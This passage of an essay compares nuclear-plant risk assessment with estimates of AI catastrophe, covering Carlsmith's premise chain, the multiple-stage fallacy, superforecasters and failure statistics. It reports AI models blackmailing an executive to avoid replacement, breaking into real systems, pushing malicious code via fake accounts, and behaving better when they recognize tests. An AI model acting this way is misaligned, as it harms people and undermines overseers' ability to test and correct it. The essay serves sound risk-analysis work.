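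Open Philanthropy asked other researchers to review the report and supply their own probabilities. The forecaster Eli Lifland gave 65, 90, 75, 90, 80 and 95%, which multiply to 30%. One sceptical reviewer gave 75, 20, 0.1, 30, 0.5 and 98%, which multiply to about 0.00002%. The two totals differ by a factor of more than a million, although both people used the same tree. Analysts must also supply the probabilities in a reactor's event tree, but fault trees and failure records leave them much less room for choice.

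The chain does show where the two reviewers disagree. They nearly agree about feasibility, but alignment difficulty and disempowerment alone account for a factor of 120,000 between their estimates. Carlsmith intended his numbers to be used this way.

Two premises can also share a hidden assumption. In *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, Thorstad (2026) argues that the same thesis supports two of Carlsmith's premises. The thesis is that power is useful for so many goals that agents with very different goals will tend to pursue it. This is supposed to make alignment difficult, because it is hard to find useful goals that power would not serve, and to make misaligned systems very damaging, because power serves most of the goals they might have.

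The argument depends on a strong version of the thesis, in which AI systems want power so much that they would permanently disempower humanity to get it. Thorstad finds no good argument for that version. He writes that money would help him achieve many of his goals, but he wouldn't rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also cares about other people and the law.

If Thorstad is right, both premises lose much of their support at once, much as two pumps stop when their common power supply fails. An engineer would enter the power supply as a basic event under both pumps. Carlsmith's chain has no separate entry for the shared assumption. He allows for it only through conditioning, saying that the probability of serious damage goes up a lot once he assumes strong incentives and difficult alignment. Thorstad restates the premises as unconditional claims, which makes them easier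 to examine separately, but their probabilities could not simply be multiplied because the claims are not independent.

### The multiple-stage fallacy

The most common objection to such chains is that they make almost anything look unlikely. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), called this the multiple-stage fallacy. His main example was a forecast by the statistician Nate Silver. In August 2015, Silver listed six stages that Donald Trump would have to pass to win the Republican nomination, gave each a 50% chance and arrived at about 2%. After Trump had passed four of them, Silver's numbers implied a 25% chance that he would pass the other two, while the odds on prediction markets were 74%.

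Yudkowsky's main explanation is that people estimate the later stages without fully assuming that the earlier ones have happened. Someone who imagines Trump winning the early contests doesn't revise their view of him as much as someone who watches it happen. People also overlook other routes to the same outcome. Finally, they prefer moderate probabilities, particularly if they have read about the dangers of overconfidence, so a longer list of stages gives a lower answer. The 74% in the markets required something like 90% for one of the remaining stages and 80% for the other, and Yudkowsky thinks few people would have dared to give such high figures without a market to support them.

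Multiplying conditional probabilities is still a valid rule of probability. If they are right and every stage is necessary, the product is right however many stages there are. The Trump example is also weak evidence of how often people make these mistakes, because Yudkowsky chose it when the forecast was already failing. Yudkowsky also criticized Jeff Kaufman's estimate of the chance that cryonics will work. Kaufman replied that he had used conditional probabilities and had left out other routes because he thought them much less likely. He wanted to see more cases before anyone called the method a fallacy.

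Carlsmith discusses these objections in his report. He answers that a forecaster who uses very few premises, or none, can make the opposite mistake by overlooking how many things have to happen. As a check, he gives a version with three premises: feasibility at 65%, alignment difficulty at 35%, and disempowerment on a catastrophic scale at 20%. The product is 4.6%.

This version drops the requirement for strong incentives, so it covers every scenario in the longer version and a few more. Its probability should therefore be at least as high, but it is about half a percentage point lower. Carlsmith rounds both to 5% and regards small differences as noise.

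Nate Soares, also of MIRI, was not reassured. Soares (2021), in *Comments on Carlsmith's "Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?"*, argues that someone who tries to sound reasonably uncertain about each of *n* steps will end up near

1/2<sup>n</sup>.

If each step has a 50% chance given the steps before it, the probability of catastrophe is about 1.6% with six steps and 12.5% with three. Carlsmith's estimate of 5% falls between these figures, and Soares worries that it mostly reflects the multi-step format.

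Carlsmith's three-premise version did not give a much higher probability than his six-premise one, which is weak evidence that using six premises had not lowered his estimate. The evidence is weak because he was used to thinking in six premises and deliberately made the two versions consistent, so the second estimate was not independent of the first.

Soares's own estimates show some of the effect he describes. With three premises he gives 85, 95 and 95%, for a total of 77%. With six he gives 85, 100, 90, 95, 95 and 100%, for a total of 69%. Adding steps lowered his total by eight points, even though he was trying to avoid this effect and gave two of the steps 100%. He thinks his true estimate is higher than either figure. An eight-point error is noticeable, but it is much smaller than the gap between 69% and 5%, most of which comes from disagreement about AI.

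Soares and Carlsmith also disagree about how strongly the premises are connected. Soares argues that if the first few stages of a scenario described in advance come true, some underlying force is probably at work that will make the later stages likely too. Carlsmith thinks a good argument should make any such force a premise of its own. For example, if Trump's skill as a campaigner would get him through all six stages, the forecaster should estimate how skilled he is, while allowing for the chance that he wins without being skilled.

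Carlsmith doubts that a single factor connects his premises. How hard it is to align an AI system seems to have little to do with how soon someone builds one or how well governments respond. The best candidate he can find is that Yudkowsky might be right about AI in general. Evidence that Yudkowsky was right about one premise would then be a reason to trust him on the others, even if the events had no common cause. In a reactor, by contrast, losing a shared power supply can stop two pumps at once, whatever the analyst believes.

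He accepts that two of the premises are more closely connected. Soares thinks few AI systems could cause a trillion dollars of damage but not defeat humanity, so a world that has suffered such damage is probably already lost. Carlsmith replied that he was sympathetic and had been thinking of revising his 40% estimate for disempowerment.

### Making survival the chain

Carlsmith also restated his argument in positive terms, with a premise for each way things could go well. The result is 95% instead of 5%, but it comes from the same tree, because the 95% is the total probability of the branches that avoid catastrophe. Soares points out that this can't correct the bias he is worried about, because humanity now survives if any one of six things goes right, and giving each a moderate probability of around 50% pushes the chance of survival towards 63 in 64.

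Soares suggests building a chain for survival instead. Suppose that, to survive until 2070, humanity needs at least 20 years to prepare, a fairly easy alignment problem, and a research community that takes alignment seriously and is competent at it. Someone who wanted to sound moderate might assign these conditions probabilities of 50%, 75% and 60%, which would make the chance of survival 22.5%. Soares does not endorse these figures, but uses them to show that moderate probabilities favour whichever outcome doesn't require every premise in the chain to hold.

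Carlsmith found the example helpful but answered that its result depends mainly on whether survival needs all three conditions. People might still survive if they had less than 20 years, and a mediocre research community might solve an easy problem. The survival chain counts every exit as doom, and the same objection applies to his own chain, which counts every exit as safe. If humanity had an even chance of surviving after an exit from the survival chain, its overall chance of survival would be 61%.

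The two chains are compatible because one gives a lower bound on the chance of catastrophe and the other gives a lower bound on the chance of avoiding it. Someone who accepted both sets of numbers would put the chance of catastrophe between 5% and 77.5%. To narrow that range, they would have to estimate how likely catastrophe is on the exits.

In fault-tree terms, the dispute is about which gate belongs under the top event. *Conjunctive vs. disjunctive risk models*, a reference page on the Effective Altruism Forum, contrasts Carlsmith's argument, in which six conditions must all hold for catastrophe (an AND gate), with a later one by Soares, in which any of several conditions is enough (an OR gate). An engineer can determine the gate from a plant drawing, but no such drawing exists for the development of AI. Carlsmith says that dividing an argument into the right parts takes "discriminating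 taste".

Lifland made a related criticism in his review. He writes that players of a strategy board game aim for positions from which they are very likely to win. For AI, such a position would be a stable state in which nobody will deploy a system that disempowers humanity. He thinks readers of Carlsmith's premises tend to imagine one AI system and ask whether it will go wrong, whereas survival requires that no developer's system goes wrong. If ten developers each had an independent 5% chance of deploying a disastrous system, there would be about a 40% chance that at least one did. Very high probabilities for some premises might therefore be justified, even if they feel overconfident.

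Carlsmith agreed that his report could have put more emphasis on this kind of stable state, but he did not want to estimate the chance of a good future in general, because that would bring in misuse, mediocre outcomes and risks unrelated to AI. Lifland replied that Carlsmith could instead ask only which states would be stable enough to prevent an obvious catastrophe. A tree built around that question would need branches for the number of developers and how well they coordinate, which the six premises include only implicitly.

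### What the superforecasters said

With funding from Open Philanthropy, the forecasting company Good Judgment asked 21 superforecasters to assign probabilities to Carlsmith's premises. The forecasters first worked alone, then questioned one another on a shared platform, and gave their final answers in May 2023. The table shows the median for each premise and the running product.

| Premise | Carlsmith, 2021 | Superforecasters, 2023 | Carlsmith's running product | Running product of the medians |
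|---|---|---|---|---|
| Feasibility | 65% | 80% | 65% | 80% |
| Incentives | 80% | 90% | 52% | 72% |
| Alignment difficulty | 40% | 58% | 20.8% | 41.8% |
| Damage | 65% | 25% | 13.5% | 10.4% |
| Disempowerment | 40% | 5% | 5.4% | 0.5% |
| Catastrophe | 95% | 40% | 5.1% | 0.2% |

By the superforecasters' medians, the early premises, that APS systems will be feasible, tempting and hard to align, are together twice as likely to hold as Carlsmith thought. Their figure for a trillion dollars of damage was also close to his. They disagreed with him mostly about whether the problem would then grow into the loss of human control, to which he gave a 40% chance and they gave 5%.

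The median estimates for the six premises multiply to about 0.2%. But when Good Judgment asked for the probability that all six premises are true, the median answer was 1%, five times as high. Someone who believes in the multiple-stage fallacy could cite this as an example, since multiplying the separate estimates gave a lower number than asking for the overall probability directly.

The median forecasts for each premise need not multiply to the median total, even if every forecaster is consistent. Suppose three people judge a chain of two premises. One gives 10% and 10%, another gives 20% and 90%, and the third gives 90% and 20%. Their totals are 1%, 18% and 18%, so the median total is 18%. But the median for each premise is 20%, and 20% of 20% is only 4%. The product of the medians can also be higher than the median total. If the three people gave 10% and 90%, 90% and 10%, and 50% and 50%,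 the medians would multiply to 25%, although the median total would be 9%.

The forecasters may also have been inconsistent, perhaps because they did not fully condition each answer on the earlier premises, or because they were reluctant to write a number below 1%, like the imaginary forecaster in Narayanan and Kapoor's argument. To test these explanations, someone would have to multiply each person's six answers and compare the product with that person's own overall estimate, which can't be done from the medians alone. "The superforecasters' estimate" can therefore mean 0.2%, if one multiplies the median answers to the six premises, or 1%, if one takes the median of the overall estimates.

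Other answers suggest that wording matters too. The same group gave an 80% chance that APS systems would be feasible by 2070 but only a 40% chance of artificial general intelligence (AGI) by then. The two thresholds are defined differently, so both answers could be right, but Carlsmith wondered whether the definitions differ enough to explain the gap. The forecasters also gave a 6% chance of an existential catastrophe from out-of-control AGI by 2200, if AGI arrives by 2070. That is compatible with 1% by 2070, because it includes another 130 years in which a catastrophe could occur.

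Carlsmith lowered his confidence only a little in response. The written arguments had mostly failed to persuade him, and he was unsure how far a good record on short-term questions carries over to long-term ones. He was least inclined to defer on the final premise, about how bad it would be for humanity to lose power permanently, because he regards it as largely a question of ethics. Replacing the superforecasters' 40% for that premise with his 95% would raise the product of the medians from 0.2% to 0.5%. Past events can't settle which figure is right, because the choice depends on a moral judgment.

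## Where the input probabilities come from

The round numbers in the blackout example are close to real ones. Between 2006 and 2020, emergency diesel generators at US nuclear plants failed to start 136 times in 61,363 attempts, or about once in 450. In those years, operating reactors lost grid power 35 times in 1,389 reactor-years, or about once every 40 reactor-years. Ma, Wierman and Kvarfordt (2021) report both counts in *Industry-Average Performance for Components and Initiating Events*, along with similar figures for dozens of kinds of valves, pumps and switches. The NRC uses the results in its PRA models.

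Carlsmith had no such record for any of his premises. But nuclear analysts don't have counts for everything either, and when they lack counts, they also ask experts.

### Collecting the counts

*NRC Reactor Operating Experience Data* (St. Germain, 2014) describes how the figures reach the analysts. Plants report equipment failures to the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations, an industry body. Regulations also require them to report more serious events, such as the loss of grid power, to the NRC. Engineers at Idaho National Laboratory read these reports and code each failure by component and type, because the plants don't write their equipment reports with PRA in mind. A second engineer independently checks every record, and twice a year the software picks a random sample for another review.

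The laboratory calculates the denominators, the number of years the reactors were operating, from two sources. Plants file monthly reports on how long they ran, and the NRC contacts each plant every morning to ask about its status.

Analysts still have to decide how far back to count failures. A longer period contains more of them, but equipment has improved since the 1980s, so old records make today's plants look worse than they are. The first edition of the study, by Eide, Wierman and colleagues (2007), mostly used data from 1998 to 2002. The 2020 update uses the most recent 15 years, which Idaho National Laboratory's *Industry Average Parameter Estimates* presents as a compromise between keeping the data recent and having enough of it. For many rarer events, such as ruptured steam generator tubes, the analysts go back to 1988.

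### From counts to distributions

Dividing 136 by 61,363 gives 0.0022, but that number alone doesn't show how uncertain it is. For failures on demand, such as a generator that doesn't start, analysts therefore use a beta distribution. This is a curve over the possible failure probabilities, and two parameters, α and β, fix its shape. Its mean is

α / (α + β).

Roughly speaking, α counts failures and β counts successes. In the simplest version, the analyst adds half a failure and half a success to the record. For example, air-operated valves failed to open 50 times in 165,942 attempts, so α is 50.5. The extra half failure matters most when the record contains no failures. Check valves, which let water flow in only one direction, never failed to open in 44,791 attempts, and the method gives them a mean failure probability of about one in 90,000 instead of zero.

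For events that happen over time, such as a running generator stopping, analysts use a gamma distribution. α is again the number of events, β is the time over which they occurred, and the mean rate is α/β. The table gives the published figures for the main inputs to a blackout calculation. Each range leaves out the lowest and highest 5% of the distribution.

| Event | Count | Exposure | Mean | 90% range |
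|---|---|---|---|---|
| Diesel generator does not start | 136 | 61,363 attempts | 0.0022 per attempt | 0.0015 to 0.0030 |
| Generator fails soon after starting | 172 | 53,343 hours | 0.0033 per hour | 0.0011 to 0.0066 |
| Generator fails later in its run | 155 | 137,584 hours | 0.0012 per hour | 0.0004 to 0.0023 |
| Operating plant loses grid power | 35 | 1,389 reactor-years | 0.025 per year | 0.0024 to 0.068 |

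On these figures, a generator that has to run for 24 hours would fail with a probability of about 0.033, counting the first hour at the higher rate. Maintenance adds 0.015, for a total of 0.048, which is close to the 0.05 in the earlier example.

The ranges depend on how much plants differ as well as on the number of failures. If all 234 generators in the data had the same chance of not starting, 136 failures would place that chance between about 0.0019 and 0.0025. The published range is more than twice as wide because the analysts also estimated the variation between plants. This variation widens the range even more for the loss of grid power, where the top is nearly 30 times the bottom. Weather accounts for much of this. It caused ten of the 35 losses, and the top of the range for those alone is about 180 times the bottom.

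### Updating with one plant's record

The industry average is only a starting point for a particular plant. Suppose a plant has lost grid power twice in 15 reactor-years. Its own record suggests a rate of 0.13 per year, about five times the industry mean, but two events are not much to go on. Bayes' theorem gives a rule for combining the two. The analyst multiplies the industry distribution (the prior) by the probability of the plant's record at each possible rate λ. For *x* events in *t* years, leaving out constants, this is

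λ<sup>α−1</sup>e<sup>−βλ</sup> × λ<sup>x</sup>e<sup>−λt</sup> = λ<sup>α+x−1</sup>e<sup>−(β+t)λ</sup>.

The result is another gamma distribution, so the analyst only has to add the plant's events to α and its years to β. The industry distribution for the loss of grid power has an α of about 1.3 and a β of 52.8. The update is therefore

- α = 1.3 + 2 = 3.3
- β = 52.8 + 15 = 67.8
- mean = 3.3 / 67.8 ≈ 0.049 per year.

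This figure is about twice the industry mean and well below the plant's own record. The blackout example assumed 0.03 losses a year. Using the new figure instead would raise the core damage frequency by about 60%.

The prior has much more influence when plants resemble one another. For generators failing to start, α is 23.8 and β is about 10,700. If one plant's generators failed to start 3 times in 300 attempts, the update would raise the mean only from 0.0022 to 0.0024, even though the plant's own failure rate was 1%. The formula could hide a few bad generators among many good ones, so Ma and colleagues tell analysts to check that a plant's record is consistent with the industry distribution before combining them. Under that distribution, a plant has only about a 3% chance of three or more failures in 300 attempts, so the analyst should ask whether these generators belong with the others.

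### Pipe breaks and earthquakes

US plants haven't had a large pipe break, so analysts can't estimate the frequency from event counts alone. Pressurized water reactors, the more common of the two US types, had no small, medium or large breaks of this kind in 1,096.5 reactor-years between 2003 and 2020. The analysts combine this record with an expert elicitation that the NRC published in 2008 as *Estimating Loss-of-Coolant Accident (LOCA) Frequencies Through the Elicitation Process*, usually called NUREG-1829.

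Working backward from the published parameters shows how much each source contributes. For small breaks, the experts' estimate had about the same weight as 200 reactor-years of operation. The operating record, which contained no breaks, lowered the mean frequency from about one break in 500 reactor-years to about one in 3,200. For large breaks, the experts' estimate had the weight of about 50,000 reactor-years, so the same record lowered the mean by only 2%. At the recent pace, US reactors of this type would take about 800 years to accumulate that much operation.

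The frequency of large breaks is therefore an estimate based on judgment, although it is listed with the generators and also has a gamma distribution. Its mean is 5.9 × 10<sup>-6</sup> per reactor-year. The top of its range is about 43,000 times the bottom, compared with a factor of two for generators failing to start.

The NRC's procedure limited the experts' discretion. The 12 panel members first discussed what makes pipes break and worked through a set of reference cases. Each then answered separately, mostly by estimating how much more or less likely a break would be than in a reference case, and had to give reasons. The analysts widened the ranges of experts who seemed overconfident. They then combined the answers with a geometric mean, which gives extreme opinions less influence than an ordinary average does. The physics of pipes doesn't determine which average to use, but the choice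 affects the result. If one expert says 10<sup>-4</sup> and another says 10<sup>-6</sup>, the geometric mean is 10<sup>-5</sup>, while the ordinary average is about five times as high.

Two careful groups can produce very different estimates of earthquake risk. A PRA needs the frequency of shaking that may occur at a site less than once in 10,000 years, but written records in the eastern United States cover only a few centuries. In the 1980s, Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory and the Electric Power Research Institute, which does research for the industry, each asked panels of experts to estimate these frequencies. *Severe Accident Risks* (1990), the NRC's study of five plants, used both sets of estimates with the same plant models. For Peach Bottom in Pennsylvania, the mean core damage frequency from earthquakes was 7.7 × 10<sup>-5</sup> per year with Livermore's figures and 3.1 × 10<sup>-6</sup>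 with the institute's, a factor of 25 apart. For Surry in Virginia, the factor was about five.

The NRC, the institute and the Department of Energy then set up a committee to find out what had gone wrong. In its 1997 report, the committee blamed procedure more than seismology, and its rules have guided such studies since. Under these rules, experts look at the same data and defend their models in front of one another. A separate group then builds a distribution meant to represent the range of views that informed specialists would hold, and reviewers check both the process and the result. This can remove disagreements that come from different data or from misunderstanding the question, but it can't make up for the lack of earthquake data.

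### Human error

There is less data on operators' mistakes than on pump failures, but more than on earthquakes. Operators make plenty of mistakes, but seldom during an accident that could melt the core. Human reliability analysis is the part of a PRA that estimates the probability of these mistakes. The NRC's *The SPAR-H Human Reliability Analysis Method* (2005) starts from a base probability of 0.01 for a mistake in diagnosing a problem and 0.001 for a mistake in carrying out an action. The analyst then adjusts the base probability for eight conditions, including stress, complexity, training and the time available.

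Suppose the operators have to diagnose a fault of moderate complexity under high stress. Each of these conditions doubles the probability, which comes to 0.04. If the analyst also judges that the operators have barely enough time, the method multiplies by ten, for a combined multiplier M of 40. With three or more unfavourable conditions, it uses a formula that keeps the result below one:

0.01 × M / (0.01 × (M − 1) + 1) = 0.4 / 1.39 ≈ 0.29.

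One choice about time has multiplied the estimated probability of the mistake by seven. Another analyst might reasonably have chosen differently. In *The U.S. HRA Empirical Study* (2016), the NRC compared predictions with the performance of crews in a simulator and found that teams using the same method could get quite different answers. But the manual sets the options and their multipliers, so a reviewer can trace a disagreement to a specific entry on the form.

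Carlsmith's reviewers had no agreed base probability and no list of permitted adjustments. A manual providing both for AI would make their estimates easier to compare, but not necessarily more accurate, because the base probabilities would still need a source.

### What AI developers can count

AI's closest equivalent to a failure count is a misbehaviour rate, the number of times a model does something harmful divided by the number of times it could have. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) gives both numbers. Anthropic had been testing the hacking skills of its Claude models in what it told them was a simulation without internet access. A configuration error connected some of the tests to the real internet, and in four cases a model broke into a real organization's systems.

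Anthropic first searched about 141,000 transcripts of tests in which it thought a model could have reached the internet, and found three incidents. A fourth was in a set of transcripts that this search had overlooked. The company then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts. An initial scan flagged 9.2 million of them for signs of internet access, and Claude reviewed those. The review found the same four incidents and nothing else as serious.

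The first search gives a rate of about one in 47,000, and the wider one gives a rate about 2,500 times lower, about one in 120 million, although both are based on almost the same incidents. The wider search is better evidence that no similar incident escaped notice, but most of its transcripts had little to do with hacking, so they are poor evidence of what a model does when it has the opportunity. A nuclear analyst could make a similar mistake by dividing the 136 generator failures by all the hours the generators existed instead of by the number of attempts to start them, which would make a failure look about 500 times rarer.

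The numerator would be uncertain even if the denominator were known exactly. All four incidents occurred in tests from the same outside partner and had the same kind of error behind them, so they aren't independent failures. The count also includes only incidents that someone found. Operators know at once when a generator doesn't start, but a model's misbehaviour may look like ordinary work until someone reads the transcript closely.

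Laboratory experiments avoid some of these problems because the researchers know how many opportunities the model had. In Anthropic's *Agentic Misalignment* (2025), models managed email for a fictional company and learned that an executive who planned to replace them was having an affair. Claude Opus 4 tried to blackmail him in 96 of 100 runs. Like a generator's probability of failing when it is needed, this rate applies only once the situation has arisen. To get a frequency, an analyst would also need to know how often a model in real use learns a secret about someone who is about to shut it down. The researchers designed the situation to provoke misbehaviour and did not estimate how often such situations arise.

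### Why the counts do not carry over

Failure counts for pumps and generators help predict future failures because the units are similar, their operating conditions are fairly stable and the tests resemble real demands. Copies of an AI model are more alike than two diesel generators from the same factory, because the copies are identical and the generators have different histories of wear and repair. A developer can therefore learn a lot about one version of a model by running it many times.

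The nuclear analysts could use 15 years of data on generators, but an AI developer who waited that long would have data on a model that nobody used any more. In March 2026, the evaluation group METR (2026) reviewed Anthropic's report on the risk of sabotage by Claude Opus 4.6. By August, Anthropic was assessing Claude Mythos 5 and another system that it called Model 2. *Making sense of the misalignment risk model*, a LessWrong post about the August assessment, notes that the assessment covers models only up to July 15, so it leaves out Claude Opus 5.

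An analyst could try to use data from earlier models as the industry average and update it with tests of the new one. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) takes roughly this approach in one argument, citing experience with earlier models as a reason to think that severe hidden misalignment is unlikely in the current ones. But the update requires an estimate of how much versions differ, which determines how many runs of the old model count as much as one run of the new. Nuclear analysts can estimate the equivalent number from dozens of plants. AI developers have only a short series of models, each trained somewhat differently, and Anthropic warns that abilities and tendencies might change suddenly as models grow.

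The conditions a model runs under can also change, even when the version stays the same. A diesel generator does the same job for decades, but a company can give a model new instructions, tools and permissions in an afternoon. The models in the four hacking incidents were also running without the safeguards that Anthropic adds before release, so their behaviour is relevant to what a model would do if those safeguards failed, but it doesn't directly measure what the public version would do.

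The most serious difficulty is that a model can sometimes recognize a test, whereas a generator can't tell a monthly test from a blackout. In the blackmail experiment, Anthropic also had Claude Opus 4 consider whether the situation was real. It attempted blackmail in 55.1% of the runs in which it concluded that the situation was real and in 6.5% of those in which it concluded that it was being tested. If these rates held generally and the model recognized nine out of ten tests, it would attempt blackmail in about 11% of tests but in 55% of real situations that it took to be real. The two groups of runs may have differed in other ways, so the gap doesn't reliably measure the effect of recognizing a test.

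Training can make this worse. In *Stress Testing Deliberative Alignment for Anti-Scheming Training* (2025), Schoen and colleagues trained OpenAI's o3 model not to act covertly, for example by hiding information from its users, and the rate of covert actions in their tests fell from 13% to 0.4%. The model also became more likely to recognize tests. Further experiments indicated that this recognition made it behave better, so the researchers could not rule out that it explained part of the improvement, a problem that doesn't arise when engineers test a repaired pump.

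The same disagreement arose over a real incident in 2026. During a test by the UK's AI Security Institute, Claude Mythos 5 used fake accounts to press a real software developer to approve malicious code. According to XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026), Anthropic and the institute agree that Mythos 5 was the most aggressive model tested and that newer models behaved better. They disagree about whether the newer models behaved better because of better training or because they realized they were being tested. An analyst could not settle this from the misbehaviour rates alone, because both explanations predict the same rates.

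Nuclear engineers have a milder version of the problem. For relief valves, Ma and colleagues discarded test results and used only real demands, because these better represent how the valves perform in place. This sometimes left them with very little data. For example, the safety valves on the reactor coolant system had opened in only four real demands, and failed to close again in two. The published failure probability is about 4% rather than 50%, because the analysts combined those four demands with a prior that carried much more weight. They could discard the tests because they had real demands to use instead. For an AI catastrophe, the equivalent data would come from events that everyone hopes to avoid.

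Ajeya Cotra, a researcher who works on forecasting AI risk, writes in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (2026) that there are no settled methods for finding out whether increasingly powerful AI systems might try to undermine human control. Companies publish scores on alignment tests, but she finds it hard to tell whether training has simply taught the models to do well on them. She thinks plans for outside auditors are premature because the auditors would have no agreed standard to check against.

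### METR's review

In its August report, Anthropic tried to assess the risk anyway. The section on misalignment breaks the argument into claims, much as Carlsmith did, but expresses their likelihood in words rather than numbers. One claim is that the models are "unlikely" to have strong covert capabilities, meaning an ability to do harmful things unnoticed. Another is that severe, undiscovered misalignment affecting a model's behaviour generally is "very unlikely". The company concluded that the risk of catastrophic harm from its models' misalignment was low as of July 2026.

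In October, METR published its assessment of that section, *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) agreed as a best guess that the risk was low, but mainly because the models' capabilities were limited. They gave less credit to Anthropic's safeguards or its alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that its methods would have detected a higher risk. Based on examples that Anthropic had withheld from the public version, they thought the company's monitoring was weaker than the published evidence suggested.

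Doubt about whether the checks would detect a dangerous model can greatly weaken the evidence from a pass. Suppose an analyst gives a model a 10% chance of being dangerously misaligned, and a safe model would pass the company's checks 95% of the time. If a dangerous model would pass only 5% of the time, a pass lowers the chance of danger to about 0.6%. If a dangerous model would pass 80% of the time, perhaps because it recognizes the checks, a pass lowers the chance only to 8.6%. Repeating the same checks would not help if the model recognized them every time. These probabilities are invented, and neither Anthropic nor METR has a record of dangerous models to estimate the real ones from.

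Jurkovic and colleagues describe their review as relatively lightweight. They worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report. The company could veto publication or redact any part, though it made no redactions and the reviewers changed none of their conclusions. Their agreement that the risk was low is another expert judgment, from people with better access than most. It is based mainly on the model's limited capability, so it gives less reassurance about each more capable model that follows.

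## What lies inside the analysis and what is left out

METR's review covered one company's models as of July 2026, while Carlsmith's estimate covers every AI developer in the world until 2070. A low figure for the first is therefore consistent with a high figure for the second. An estimate means little without a stated scope, which nuclear analysts define before they calculate anything.

### The edges of a nuclear PRA

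The NRC recently carried out its first Level 3 PRA in more than 30 years. Hunter, Schroeder and colleagues (2022) set out its scope in *U.S. NRC Level 3 Probabilistic Risk Assessment (PRA) Project*. The study describes a real plant with two pressurized water reactors, as it stood in 2012. It covers the reactors, the spent fuel pools and the dry storage casks, in every operating state and for both internal and external hazards. It excludes fresh fuel, radioactive waste and minor sources such as calibration devices, as well as terrorism and sabotage.

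The NRC then divided this scope into smaller analyses. Hunter and colleagues cover only internal events at a single reactor running at power. Wood, Kuritzky and colleagues (2025), in *U.S. NRC Level 3 Probabilistic Risk Assessment Project*, cover a reactor that is shut down or at low power. Other volumes cover fires, earthquakes, high winds, the fuel pools and the casks, and a final one combines the risks for the whole site.

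Each analysis has a long but finite list of parts. For the reactor at power, the initiating events range from a turbine trip to a rupture of the reactor vessel. More than 40 fault trees cover the plant's systems and functions, and others cover seven support systems, such as cooling water and compressed air for the instruments. The list also includes specific human errors, such as an operator failing to line up a particular pump within 13 minutes of losing a cooling system.

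An analysis with a precise boundary can also become outdated. The plant has since installed better pump seals and portable backup equipment, so the NRC reran the calculations to include them. It still warns readers not to use the study to judge the risk at the actual plant.

The end state is precisely defined too. Analysts commonly count a core as damaged once a simulation shows the hottest point of the metal tubes around the fuel exceeding 2,200 °F (about 1,200 °C). Around that temperature, the metal reacts with steam fast enough to add a lot of heat. The threshold is a convention, and the fuel itself melts only at a much higher temperature, but two analysts who run the same simulation will agree on which sequences exceed it.

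### Searching for missing accidents

The total leaves out any accident that nobody has listed, so analysts search for omissions in several ways. One method starts from physics. Fuel overheats only if it produces heat faster than the plant removes it, so every overheating accident involves too much power or too little cooling. Analysts divide each of these into narrower causes until they are specific enough to be initiating events.

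In another search, called a failure modes and effects analysis, engineers go through a system component by component, ask how each could fail and trace what would follow. They also compare their list with those for similar plants, read the records of past shutdowns and ask the plant's staff what the list is missing. Outside reviewers then check the work against an NRC-endorsed standard from two engineering societies.

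The standard lets analysts drop some hazards they have considered and judged unimportant, but each dropped hazard still carries some risk. If the cutoff were a core damage frequency of one in a million per year, 30 hazards just below it would together contribute almost 3 × 10<sup>-5</sup> per year, about a hundred times the blackout example's figure. Analysts can also include a hazard but misjudge its size, as with the 2011 tsunami, which was far higher than the Fukushima plant's defences.

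None of this proves that a list is complete. The argument from physics guarantees that every accident falls under one of two headings, but it doesn't supply the entries below them. Comparing lists has a similar limit. Suppose two teams each find 40 initiating events, and 36 of them are the same. If the teams searched independently and every event was equally easy to find, the total number would be about

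40 × 40 / 36 ≈ 44.

The two teams found 44 events between them, and the overlap between their lists suggests that few are missing. However, if both teams trained with the same handbooks, they could overlook the same event without reducing that overlap. An analyst could make any list complete by adding an entry for "everything else", but would have no records from which to estimate its frequency.

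### Opponents who can see the defences

Leaving out attackers might make a real difference to the total, unlike leaving out calibration devices. Even if Rasmussen's team had found a reliable rate of attempted sabotage, it would not have been enough, because an attacker can look at the safeguards before deciding what to do.

Suppose a secure site has a north entrance and a south entrance, and the chance that someone attacks it in a given year is 0.1. From past attempts, the analyst expects 80% of attackers to use the north entrance, where they would succeed 40% of the time. The other 20% use the south entrance, where they would succeed 30% of the time. The annual chance of a successful attack is

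0.1 × (0.8 × 0.4 + 0.2 × 0.3) = 0.038.

The owner can afford a few guards. Putting them all at the north entrance would lower an attacker's chance of success there to 5%, and dividing them between the entrances would lower it to 15% at both. The table compares the results of an event tree that keeps the 80–20 split with the results if the attacker sees the guards and chooses the easier entrance.

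| Defence | Success at north entrance | Success at south entrance | Annual risk with a fixed split | Annual risk if the attacker picks the easier entrance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No guards | 40% | 30% | 3.8% | 4.0% |
| All guards at north entrance | 5% | 30% | 1.0% | 3.0% |
| Guards divided | 15% | 15% | 1.5% | 1.5% |

The event tree implies that the owner should put every guard at the north entrance. The attacker would then go south, and the risk would be three times what the tree predicts and twice what it would be with the guards divided. The tree has the right chance of success at each entrance, but it wrongly uses a fixed rate for the attacker's choice, as if it were a generator's failure to start. Improving one of a plant's generators doesn't make the other two fail more often.

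If the number of attacks stays the same, a fixed split can only make the site look safer than it is. The event tree takes a weighted average of the chances of success, whereas the attacker takes the highest, which an average can't exceed. Guards may also deter some attackers altogether, and ignoring this would make the site look less safe than it is.

In 2006, the US Department of Homeland Security used an event tree to compare 28 biological agents that terrorists might release. Specialists supplied the probabilities, including those of the attackers' decisions. In a 2008 report, a National Research Council committee identified mathematical errors and needless complexity in the assessment. Its more basic objection was that the probability that an adversary will choose a course of action "should be an output of analysis, not an input". The committee advised the department not to base decisions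 on the assessment until it had corrected these problems.

The committee's proposed remedies appear in the National Academies' *Improving the Department of Homeland Security's Biological Threat Risk Assessment*, a chapter of the same report. In one of them, the defender makes investments that the attacker can see, the attacker chooses the most damaging option that remains, and the defender then limits the damage with whatever is in place. If D(d, a) is the expected damage from attack *a* against defence *d*, and M(d, a) is the part of it that the response prevents, the defender looks for the *d* that minimizes

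max<sub>a</sub> [D(d, a) − M(d, a)].

In the two-entrance example, this rule divides the guards. The committee calls the approach very conservative, because it prepares for the worst attack. An attacker who wanted something other than maximum damage would do less harm than the model predicts.

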